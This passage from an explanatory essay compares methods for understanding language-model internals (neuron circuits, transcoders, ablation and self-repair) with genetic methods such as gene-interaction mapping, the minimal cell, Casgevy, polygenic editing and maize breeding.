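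The replacement model may also respond differently from the original to the same change. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models are reasonably similar. The differences grow over later layers, and the replacement model can get the size of an effect badly wrong even when the direction is roughly right. A developer may be able to use a graph like this to choose which features to adjust, but it's a poor guide to the size of the adjustment, which the dose test requires.

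*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another way a graph can be misleading. In a toy network with a known mechanism, transcoders gave the right output but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, because common versions of the penalty on readings can favor this. Some of the direct path from Dallas to Austin could be such an artifact.

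The model used several parallel paths on almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied. Their most consistent finding was that its mechanisms are complex, and they concluded that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully.

### Small circuits made of neurons

SAEs and transcoders are built on the assumption that neurons are the wrong parts to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent".

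They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of the model's preference for "are" over "is". If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and the slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4. They kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference with every neuron averaged) / (preference in the full model − preference with every neuron averaged)

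A perfect circuit scores 1. Suppose the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron set to its average value, and 4.8 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should reduce the preference as much as averaging every neuron does.

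About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, so neurons gave circuits as small as SAE features did. Earlier studies had missed this partly because they measured a layer's output, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way to calculate the slopes closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than their transcoders, but Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team chose neurons by how active they were, not by their effect on the output.

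Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Those 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's answer as expected. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

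This is impressive agreement between two different models and two different kinds of parts. But the diagram uses only 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they started from the top 1,000 neurons for the verb task and removed connections rather than neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

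The circuit of 200 neurons explains only the choice between "is" and "are". The other neurons, at their average activations, can still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb. Association studies have the same limit. The variants for height help explain differences in height between people, but not how a body grows.

### Goodfire's case for readable neurons

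Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims more broadly that most neurons are readable and that researchers misinterpreted the evidence for superposition. He went back to the 2019 circuit and found that no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network can't have been storing the car there. He knows of no other published example.

He also retrained the image network InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader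 categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is strong evidence that InceptionV1's neurons were hard to interpret because of its design, though it doesn't rule out superposition in other networks. Design may also help explain the poor result for AlexNet, which is even older.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs may mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with trillions of weights.

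The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on one scale, because the models, the tools and the standard of success all changed. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation a researcher includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it may have several jobs if the weak activations count. He thinks many neurons gain related meanings like these during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron easier to understand, but silencing it to remove one meaning might still disturb the others.

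The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons in a layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers set all but the strongest 7.8% of activations among the chosen experts' neurons to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, which is like lowering the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. But as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs, a small rise in loss can represent a lot of lost training when a model already predicts well.

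Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. It also used them to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When a neuron was removed, putting its simulated values into the original model repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair at best. Text written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

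That last result is a forecast about new inputs. The 95% is less impressive, since random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would be a fairer test. All of these are forecasts of what a neuron will do, which is only one step towards forecasting what the model will do.

### Prompts, routers and larger models

The strongest doubts about Goodfire's results concern the text used to get them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web pages may do something else on a jailbreak. The post suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and puzzles whose rules the model must work out from the prompt.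 It also proposes a good minimum standard, that an explanation of a model's behavior should tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would.

Genetic variants associated with height predict it much less accurately outside the European-ancestry groups that supplied most of the data. Nobody yet knows how much accuracy neuron descriptions lose on text that differs from the text used to produce them.

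The choice of model may also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The difference was larger when the router used a smaller share of the experts. But Cammarata's audits found the two kinds of model roughly similar, so the effect of model type is unsettled.

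inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, suggests that the router may deserve some of the credit. Its researchers found that expert neurons in two models looked unusually selective on the tokens the router sent them. When they sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model. The router's choice of expert there depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over. They also note that Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is active on every token, out of the pruning. If they count its neurons, the share kept under Goodfire's rule is about 18%, not 7.8%.

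Their main experiment covered 23 open models. For each, they measured how many neurons they had to keep active for each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number rose sixfold from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, but only 1.4-fold in the Granite family. So larger models can look simpler by percentage even though researchers have more neurons to examine.

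These counts are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because the tasks are very different. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions on ordinary text, whereas the 200 only have to preserve a preference between two verbs. Still, a complete account of how a large model predicts the next word is unlikely to be short.

### Readable parts and distributed behavior

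A behavior can depend on many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about who wrote a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron added "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

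They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could follow how the model recalled it, even though no single neuron stored it. In a second post, they report that individual neurons can also help steer models and detect harmful text, though trained classifiers usually detect it better.

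The number of neurons that matter varies from one behavior to another, much as the number of genes involved varies from one trait to another. Sickle cell disease is caused by mutations in a single gene, while height is influenced by thousands of genetic variants. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a small exploratory study of the model Gemma-2-2B, found that changing about five neurons in late layers could reverse some of the model's decisions, while other behaviors were spread across more neurons. This shows only that changing five neurons can be enough to reverse a decision. Hundreds of others may normally contribute to it.

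Making a model's components more readable may not reduce the number that shape a behavior. Herbst and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models had more readable neurons than dense models, but *Deconstructing Pre-training (2026)* found that one mixture-of-experts model spread its knowledge more widely than a dense model did. Disabling the ten most important attention heads lowered the dense model's score on recalling factual relationships by more than 50%, and the mixture-of-experts model's by less than 10%.

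## Removal experiments in cells, chips and networks

One way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what changes. Biologists delete or disable genes (*knockouts*), neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and interpretability researchers ablate neurons, attention heads or whole layers. A change shows that the part had an effect, which an association or a readable label alone can't establish.

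If removing a part changes nothing, the part may still matter. A plane that can fly on one engine can lose either of its two engines and keep flying, but not both. A car drives normally without its spare tire until it gets a flat. If removing a part does break something, the part may have had only a general role. Taking out a car's battery silences the radio, but the battery also powers the lights and the starter.

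### Yeast genes, one and two at a time

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and roughly 1,000 of them are essential, meaning the cell dies without them, according to the Saccharomyces Genome Database's *New & Noteworthy*. Biologists can delete any one of the other 5,000 and the cell will still live. Many of these genes may back one another up, since evolution is unlikely to have kept 5,000 useless ones.

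Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* by disrupting genes in pairs and comparing each result with a forecast that assumes the two effects are independent. If deleting gene A lowers a cell's growth to 90% of normal and deleting gene B lowers it to 80%, the forecast for deleting both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A *genetic interaction* is a departure from this forecast. Growth of 40% would be a negative interaction, which can mean that each gene had been compensating for the loss of the other. Growth of 80% would be a positive interaction, which can happen when both genes help to build the same molecular machine, because once the first deletion has broken it, the second does no further harm.

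The team made more than 23 million double mutants, covering 5,416 genes. They used partly working versions of essential genes so the cells survived. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. The average gene interacted with around 165 others, or 3% of those tested, and essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

For most pairs, then, the two single knockouts predict the double mutant well. But the number of exceptions grows with the number of genes deleted. Ten genes form 45 pairs, so at a rate of 3%, deleting ten genes at random should produce one or two interactions. A hundred genes form 4,950 pairs, so deleting them should produce about 150, not counting interactions among three or more genes.

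The interactions also helped reveal what genes do, because genes with similar sets of partners tend to have similar functions. One uncharacterized essential gene had much the same partners as genes that process the ends of messenger RNA. The researchers predicted that it had the same function, and when they weakened it, the cells processed their RNA badly. Deleting this gene alone would have shown only that yeast can't live without it.

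The same approach now works in human cells. In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) disrupted 17,724 genes one at a time in a laboratory cell line, and only about 22% of the disruptions significantly changed growth. They also found about 89,000 interactions among some 4 million pairs of genes. According to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026), the pairs tested are about 2.5% of all possible pairs, and the team doesn't expect to measure the rest but hopes to predict which ones are worth testing.

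Growth in a dish is also a narrow test of what a gene does. Disabling the insulin gene would probably not affect these cells, because they have no body to supply with insulin.

### A minimal cell with unknown parts

Another approach is to keep removing genes until the cell needs all that remain. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a synthetic version of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* with 901 genes. They first designed a smaller genome from what biologists already knew about each gene, but *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that it did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted the genes at random to see which the cell could lose. It could easily do without 432 of them, and 240 were essential. Losing any of the other 229 slowed growth to some degree.

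The result, in 2016, was JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes. It takes about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the original. The designers couldn't delete every gene that the cell could lose individually, because losing certain combinations would have killed it or badly slowed its growth. In 2016, 149 of the 473 genes had no fully specified function, and 79 of those didn't fit even a broad category (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019, *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*). The designers had written the whole genome and knew that the cell needed nearly every gene, but they could not say exactly what almost a third of the genes did.

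Biologists have since suggested functions for several dozen of these genes. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) studied 56 that were still unexplained after the first follow-up work. They compared the sequences and predicted structures of the genes' proteins with those of known proteins, and found informative matches for 16. One looks like a transporter that brings sugar into the cell. Nobody has yet tested these predictions by experiment, and the researchers propose no function for the other 40.

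Some of the matches are puzzling because several of the genes resemble bacterial toxins or antitoxins, which a cell growing alone in a rich broth shouldn't need. A cell may need an antitoxin only because it also makes the toxin. In the original bacterium, disrupting one antitoxin gene was lethal, most likely because nothing then blocked the toxin made by the gene next door. JCVI-syn3.0 doesn't have that toxin gene, yet disrupting the antitoxin gene still slows its growth, so the protein may have another function. In other cases, disrupting one gene may interfere with a neighboring gene that the cell needs, so that the disrupted gene is wrongly identified as the needed one.

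### The microprocessor experiment

Biologists can't easily tell how often removal experiments mislead them, because nobody has a full account of a cell or a brain to check the results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's standard methods on a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. This was the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Their simulation of the chip gave the state of all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) at every moment as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They wanted to see whether the methods would recover what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip, namely that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers.

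Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors aren't specialized for particular games, although a neuroscientist might infer from the results that some are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Each belongs to a simple, general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and whether a game starts depends on how it uses those circuits. Jonas and Kording therefore call the apparent specialization "grossly misleading".

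Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. When the researchers reduced all the activity to six patterns, they identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this didn't explain how the chip processes information. The full wiring diagram did make it possible to simulate the chip exactly, and so to forecast its behavior by running the simulation.

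The study divided neuroscientists. Some accused Jonas of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain has backup circuits, rewires itself as it learns and evolved to do specialized tasks, whereas engineers designed the chip to run any program. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, and thought most thoughtful people in the field already believed the paper's argument. Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from processors to brains. They also think they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum.

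Like the chip's wiring, a language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, and researchers can repeat a run exactly. But a language model is more like the brain in where it stores information. The code for *Donkey Kong* was in memory outside the processor, so nobody could have found the game among the transistors. A language model's information about Texas is mostly in its weights, so there is more reason to look for it there. Researchers can also choose prompts that isolate one operation, as Arora and colleagues did with "is" and "are", which is close to the experiment that Jonas and Kording wished they could have done.

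### Removing parts in combination

Removing one part at a time can be badly misleading, even in a very small network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary program to produce a network that plays *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. When they removed one particular neuron along with all 11 of its connections, the score hardly changed. When they removed only that neuron's connection to itself, the score fell more than after any other single removal. Presumably the damaged neuron sent misleading signals, which harmed play more than having no signals from it.

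Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's *Shapley value*, which is the average contribution it makes over every possible order of adding the parts back. Suppose the plane with two engines scores 1 if it can fly and 0 if it can't. Whichever engine comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each engine's Shapley value is therefore ½, whereas removing either one from the complete plane would suggest that it's worth 0.

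By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most important in the network. For a few pairs of parts, removing the second also restored performance that had been lost by removing the first. A developer who removed parts only one at a time would miss both results.

Fakhar and Hilgetag had to use a sample of 1,000 orders even for their tiny network. The neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs, over 4,000 times the number of double mutants in the yeast study.

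### Compensation in language models

Large language models can partly make up for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-weight model and factual questions such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from a score for each token. The researchers calculated how much each layer's output added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt and measured how far the score fell.

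If later layers did not compensate, removing a layer should lower the score by at least as much as the layer had added, and perhaps by more if later layers depended on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In the examples studied most closely, removing one attention layer caused a later attention layer to add more to the answer's score. Some later layers of neurons, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it by less. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score. If removing it leads one later layer to add 1 more and another to subtract 1 less, the score falls by only 1. Judging by the fall alone would underestimate the layer's usual contribution by two-thirds.

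Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this compensation to a rescaling step, which needs no backup component. The step divides the model's activations by their overall size. Suppose the final activations have a strength of 8 in the direction of the answer and 6 at right angles to it. Their overall size is √(64 + 36) = 10, so the answer's strength after rescaling is 0.8. Removing a head that supplied 3 of the 8 leaves 5. The overall size drops to √(25 + 36), or about 7.8, so the rescaled strength falls to about 0.64. It would have fallen to 0.5 if the divisor had stayed at 10. Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair is noisy, which makes it hard to correct for with a fixed adjustment.

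More recent work suggests that models use something similar in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighboring layers in seven families of open models, mostly released by 2024. In five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The measure used was 1 for outputs in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged about −0.2, so when two outputs are the same size, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's output.

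When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction also changed roughly in step. Removing a layer should therefore remove much of the correction to it, so the net loss should be smaller than the layer's output suggests. Patrawala and colleagues think that layers add candidate features and later layers remove those that don't fit. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, so it doesn't hold for all language models. Nobody has reported the same test on the strongest current models.

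Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, note that models often keep their overall behavior after losing entire layers. They infer that single components offer much less insight than the organization among them. Compensation by the remaining components supports the point about organization, but it also means that a component whose removal changes little may do a lot in the intact model. The argument therefore doesn't show that studying such a component is a waste of time.

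Some very small parts are also indispensable. In 2024 Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight, out of billions, could ruin a language model's ability to produce sensible text. Someone who removed weights at random would be very unlikely to hit one of these, and could wrongly conclude that no single weight matters much. Because the damage is so general, such a weight probably supports the model's overall operation rather than storing any particular knowledge.

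### Where the robustness comes from

Cells and networks can both survive the loss of most single parts, but for different reasons. A cell may have several genes that do similar jobs. For example, Costanzo and colleagues found relatively few interactions for one large family of yeast genes that make molecular pumps, probably because several members can replace a missing one. Cells also regulate themselves. The feedback that steadies testosterone in men can offset a change in how much the body makes, without a spare copy of any gene.

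In a language model, much of the robustness comes from *residual connections*. Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it:

total after a layer = total before it + the layer's output

If a researcher removes one layer from a network with residual connections, the earlier layers' outputs still reach the later layers. Without these connections, each layer would receive only the output of the one before it, so removing a layer would cut off the later layers from the earlier ones.

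Training must explain the rest, but how is unclear. Organisms face harmful mutations in every generation, so selection can favor backups. Some networks are trained under similar conditions with *dropout*, which switches off random parts so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so it had never run with a missing layer during training. Its ability to compensate was probably a side effect of something useful in normal operation. The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found are a plausible candidate for that useful function, since they were absent early in training and grew stronger as it went on.

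Compensation is easier to isolate in a network than in a cell, because biologists cannot freeze the rest of a cell while they measure the effect of a deletion. A yeast strain grows for many generations after a deletion, and its cells can change the activity of thousands of genes. A language model compensates within a single run, with its weights unchanged. Researchers can hold the later layers at their original activations to measure a component's direct contribution, then let those layers respond and measure the difference.

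The results still depend on the model and the prompts. He and colleagues found that equally accurate models can rely on circuits of different sizes, so removing a component may matter in one model but not in another. A developer who removes a component to stop a harmful behavior has to test many kinds of prompts, because other components may take over on some of them.

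## Changing traits by gene editing and breeding

Biologists can change a trait by editing DNA or by choosing which plants and animals to breed. Editing has worked best on diseases caused by a single gene. Breeders have transformed traits that depend on a great many genes without knowing which genes they were changing.

### Sickle cell disease

Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In people with sickle cell disease, a fault in the gene for one of its parts, β-globin, makes the hemoglobin clump together. The cells stiffen into a sickle shape and block small blood vessels. Casgevy, the first approved therapy to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, makes the patient's cells produce a different hemoglobin without correcting the fault in the β-globin gene.

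A fetus makes hemoglobin with γ-globin in place of β-globin, so the faulty gene does little harm before birth. Around birth, a protein called BCL11A switches γ-globin off. Some people inherit variants that keep them making fetal hemoglobin for life, and those who also have the sickle cell fault are much less ill than others with it, according to *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells*. This gave researchers good evidence that more fetal hemoglobin would help. Most gene-editing treatments now in trials for these blood diseases raise fetal hemoglobin instead of correcting the faulty gene.

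Association studies helped to find the target. In 2007 and 2008, two of them linked three places in the genome to fetal hemoglobin levels in people without anemia (*The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease*). One was in the *BCL11A* gene, which biologists had studied for its work in immune cells and the brain but had not connected with hemoglobin. When researchers inactivated the gene in mice with sickle cell disease, the symptoms went away (*Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation*). The common variant that led researchers to *BCL11A* has a much smaller effect than the therapy does. The gene is a clear exception to Boyle and colleagues' warning that a gene near a weak signal may be a poor drug target.

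To make the treatment, technicians take blood stem cells from the patient and cut their DNA at an enhancer that the *BCL11A* gene needs in developing red blood cells. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, adding or losing a few DNA letters. This destroys a spot where a transcription factor binds, so the cell makes less BCL11A and more γ-globin (*Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies*). Doctors clear out the patient's old stem cells with chemotherapy and then infuse the edited ones.

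Targeting an enhancer matters for the side-effect test because the *BCL11A* gene has other functions. *Precision Editing as a Therapeutic Approach for β-Hemoglobinopathies* reports that mice lacking the whole gene make too few B cells, a type of immune cell, and die around birth. Cutting only the red-cell enhancer mostly preserves the gene's other functions in the blood, and editing the cells outside the body keeps the change out of the brain. So researchers who knew about a gene's pleiotropy could work around it. The chemotherapy has serious side effects, but they come from the delivery method, not the edit.

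Casgevy does well on the forecasting test. Researchers predicted that the edit would help, based on its mechanism, experiments in mice and people who make fetal hemoglobin throughout life. The first two patients, reported in 2021, responded well (*What did CRISPR-Cas9 accomplish in its first 10 years?*). Casgevy doesn't strictly pass the dose test, because the repairs differ from cell to cell and doctors can't set a particular level of fetal hemoglobin. This hardly matters for this disease, since patients benefit from a large increase without needing an exact level.

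The UK was the first country to authorize Casgevy, in 2023. In July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration extended its approval to patients aged 2 and older, according to the manufacturer, Vertex (2026). Pinching (2026), in *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use*, reports that the UK extended its authorization to children aged 5 to 11 in November, with funding from NHS England.

Other single-gene diseases have no backup like fetal hemoglobin, so the edit has to correct the fault itself. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant with CPS1 deficiency, a rare disorder in which the liver can't clear the ammonia that comes from digesting protein. They used a base editor designed for his mutation, which changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. The doctors had predicted changes in this direction,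 but we can't tell how large the edit's effect was from one patient who is also on a special diet and drugs.

### Editing many variants at once

Nobody has tried to treat a polygenic disease by editing many variants in an embryo. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the possible effects in *Heritable polygenic editing*. For each of five diseases, they took variants from association studies, assumed each was a true cause, and ranked them by effect size multiplied by the frequency of the harmful version. They then estimated a person's lifetime risk of the disease with up to ten of these variants edited.

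| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Drops this large are possible, even for diseases with hundreds of small causes, partly because the ten variants aren't typical. For diabetes and heart disease, some protective versions are rare, so nearly everyone has two copies of the riskier one and has a lot to gain from an edit.

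The other reason is how the model turns genetic effects into risk. It assigns each person a *liability*, a total of genetic and other influences that follows a bell curve, and people above a threshold get the disease. If 10% of people get diabetes, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. To bring the risk down to 0.2%, the edits have to lower a person's expected liability by 1.6 standard deviations, to 2.88 below the threshold. That shift is large but not absurd, given how far a trait can move when many small effects add up.

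Because of the same curve, the forecast is sensitive to the size of the shift. Genes may have different effects in a future environment with other diets and medicines, and Visscher and colleagues allow for this by shrinking the shift. Halving it to 0.8 raises the predicted risk of diabetes to about 1.9%, which is more than nine times the original forecast but still a great improvement on 10%.

The forecast also depends on editing the true causal variants, which association studies rarely identify. Visscher and colleagues calculate that if, of the ten variants edited for coronary artery disease, the two with the largest estimated effects actually had no effect, the risk after editing would be more than three times as high as predicted. Editing the wrong variant might also change some other trait.

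Pleiotropy is harder to quantify. Visscher and colleagues call it "the norm in genetics" and add that a variant's effects may change during development, which biologists know little about. The largest predicted changes are the most worrying, such as lowering LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by about five standard deviations with five edits. That is far outside the range where association studies have measured anything. In a version of the model where people far from the average are less healthy or fertile, large edits did substantial harm.

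One proposal in the paper is to allow only combinations of protective variants that some living people already have. About one person in two billion would have all ten of the protective versions for Alzheimer's disease, so perhaps a few such people exist. Their good health would be reassuring, but they are far too few to reveal an uncommon side effect. Another proposal is to look for regulatory switches like the *BCL11A* enhancer, where one edit might have the effect of many. That requires knowing the biology, which association studies leave out.

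The technology isn't ready either. Existing tools can make dozens of edits in a cell, but not precisely enough for an embryo, and they sometimes change the wrong place in the genome. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might be feasible in about 30 years. The only gene-edited babies they discuss are the twins whose birth He Jiankui announced in 2018. He Jiankui, who was imprisoned for the experiment, had tried to make them immune to HIV.

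Polygenic editing has passed none of the three tests, because the only evidence for it is a calculation. Testing it would be risky and also slow, since a forecast about Alzheimer's disease in an edited embryo would take about 70 years to check.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already choose among embryos by polygenic score. A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and ranks the embryos. Choosing among embryos avoids editing errors, but it limits parents to the embryos they produced.

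The likely gain is easy to estimate. Brothers and sisters vary less than unrelated people do, because about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between families. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in a trait, then

average gain = k × √(R²/2) × (standard deviation of the trait)

where k is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve usually lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. For height, R² is about 0.4 among people of European ancestry and the standard deviation is about 7 centimeters. The tallest-scoring of five embryos should therefore grow up about 3.6 centimeters taller than the average of the five, and the tallest-scoring of ten about 4.8 centimeters taller. In practice the gain would be smaller, because not every embryo leads to a birth.

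Height is an unusually favorable case. With a score that explains 12% of the variation, choosing among five embryos gains less than 0.3 standard deviations, and gaining one standard deviation would take about 27,000 embryos. Visscher and colleagues likewise cite calculations that a change this large would need tens of thousands of embryos per couple. In *What's the use?*, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) discuss a theoretical analysis of screening for disease and conclude that the analysis predicts few benefits.

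Selection works better when one variant has a large effect. The ε4 version of the *APOE* gene, for example, greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. According to Visscher and colleagues, screening embryos for it could lower the lifetime risk from 5% to 3.2%, close to the 2.9% they predict from editing it.

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, found that IVF patients in some countries could already buy embryo screening based on existing polygenic scores. By May 2026, the screening covered psychiatric conditions, cancer and diabetes, as well as educational attainment, height and skin tone, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. The same review notes that fertility clinics don't offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready.

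Those warnings seem right on the evidence so far, though *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of it comes from modeling, not from children. Embryo selection may pass a weak version of the forecasting test, since the chosen embryos should do slightly better on average, at least in families whose ancestry matches that of the original studies' participants. It fails the dose test because parents can't choose the size of the change. They also can't choose one trait alone, because the embryo with the best score for diabetes comes with all its other variants.

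### A century of breeding maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, began testing whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. He started with 163 ears of one variety and created four strains, for high protein, low protein, high oil and low oil. Every year he and his successors measured the ears in each strain and planted seed from roughly the best fifth. The work began before botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws, so the first breeders had no theory of genes to guide them (Heller 2018, *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*).

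Selective breeding changed the corn's protein content almost at once. Smith (1908), in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*, reported that average protein had risen from 10.92% to 14.26% in the high-protein strain and fallen to 8.64% in the low-protein strain. Heller found that the high-protein strain averaged about 30% after 116 generations. The low-protein strain ended near 4%. Oil rose from 4.7% to over 20% in the high-oil strain and fell in the low-oil strain until the usual instrument could no longer detect it.

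These are thoroughly polygenic traits. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil strains in which at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. Breeders didn't need to find any of them, because the rule they relied on has no genes in it:

gain per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the whole generation)

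In the first nine generations of the high-oil strain, heritability was about 0.5 and oil rose by about 0.22 percentage points a generation. The chosen ears must therefore have had about 0.44 points more oil than the average ear. Their offspring inherited about half of that advantage, whichever variants it came from.

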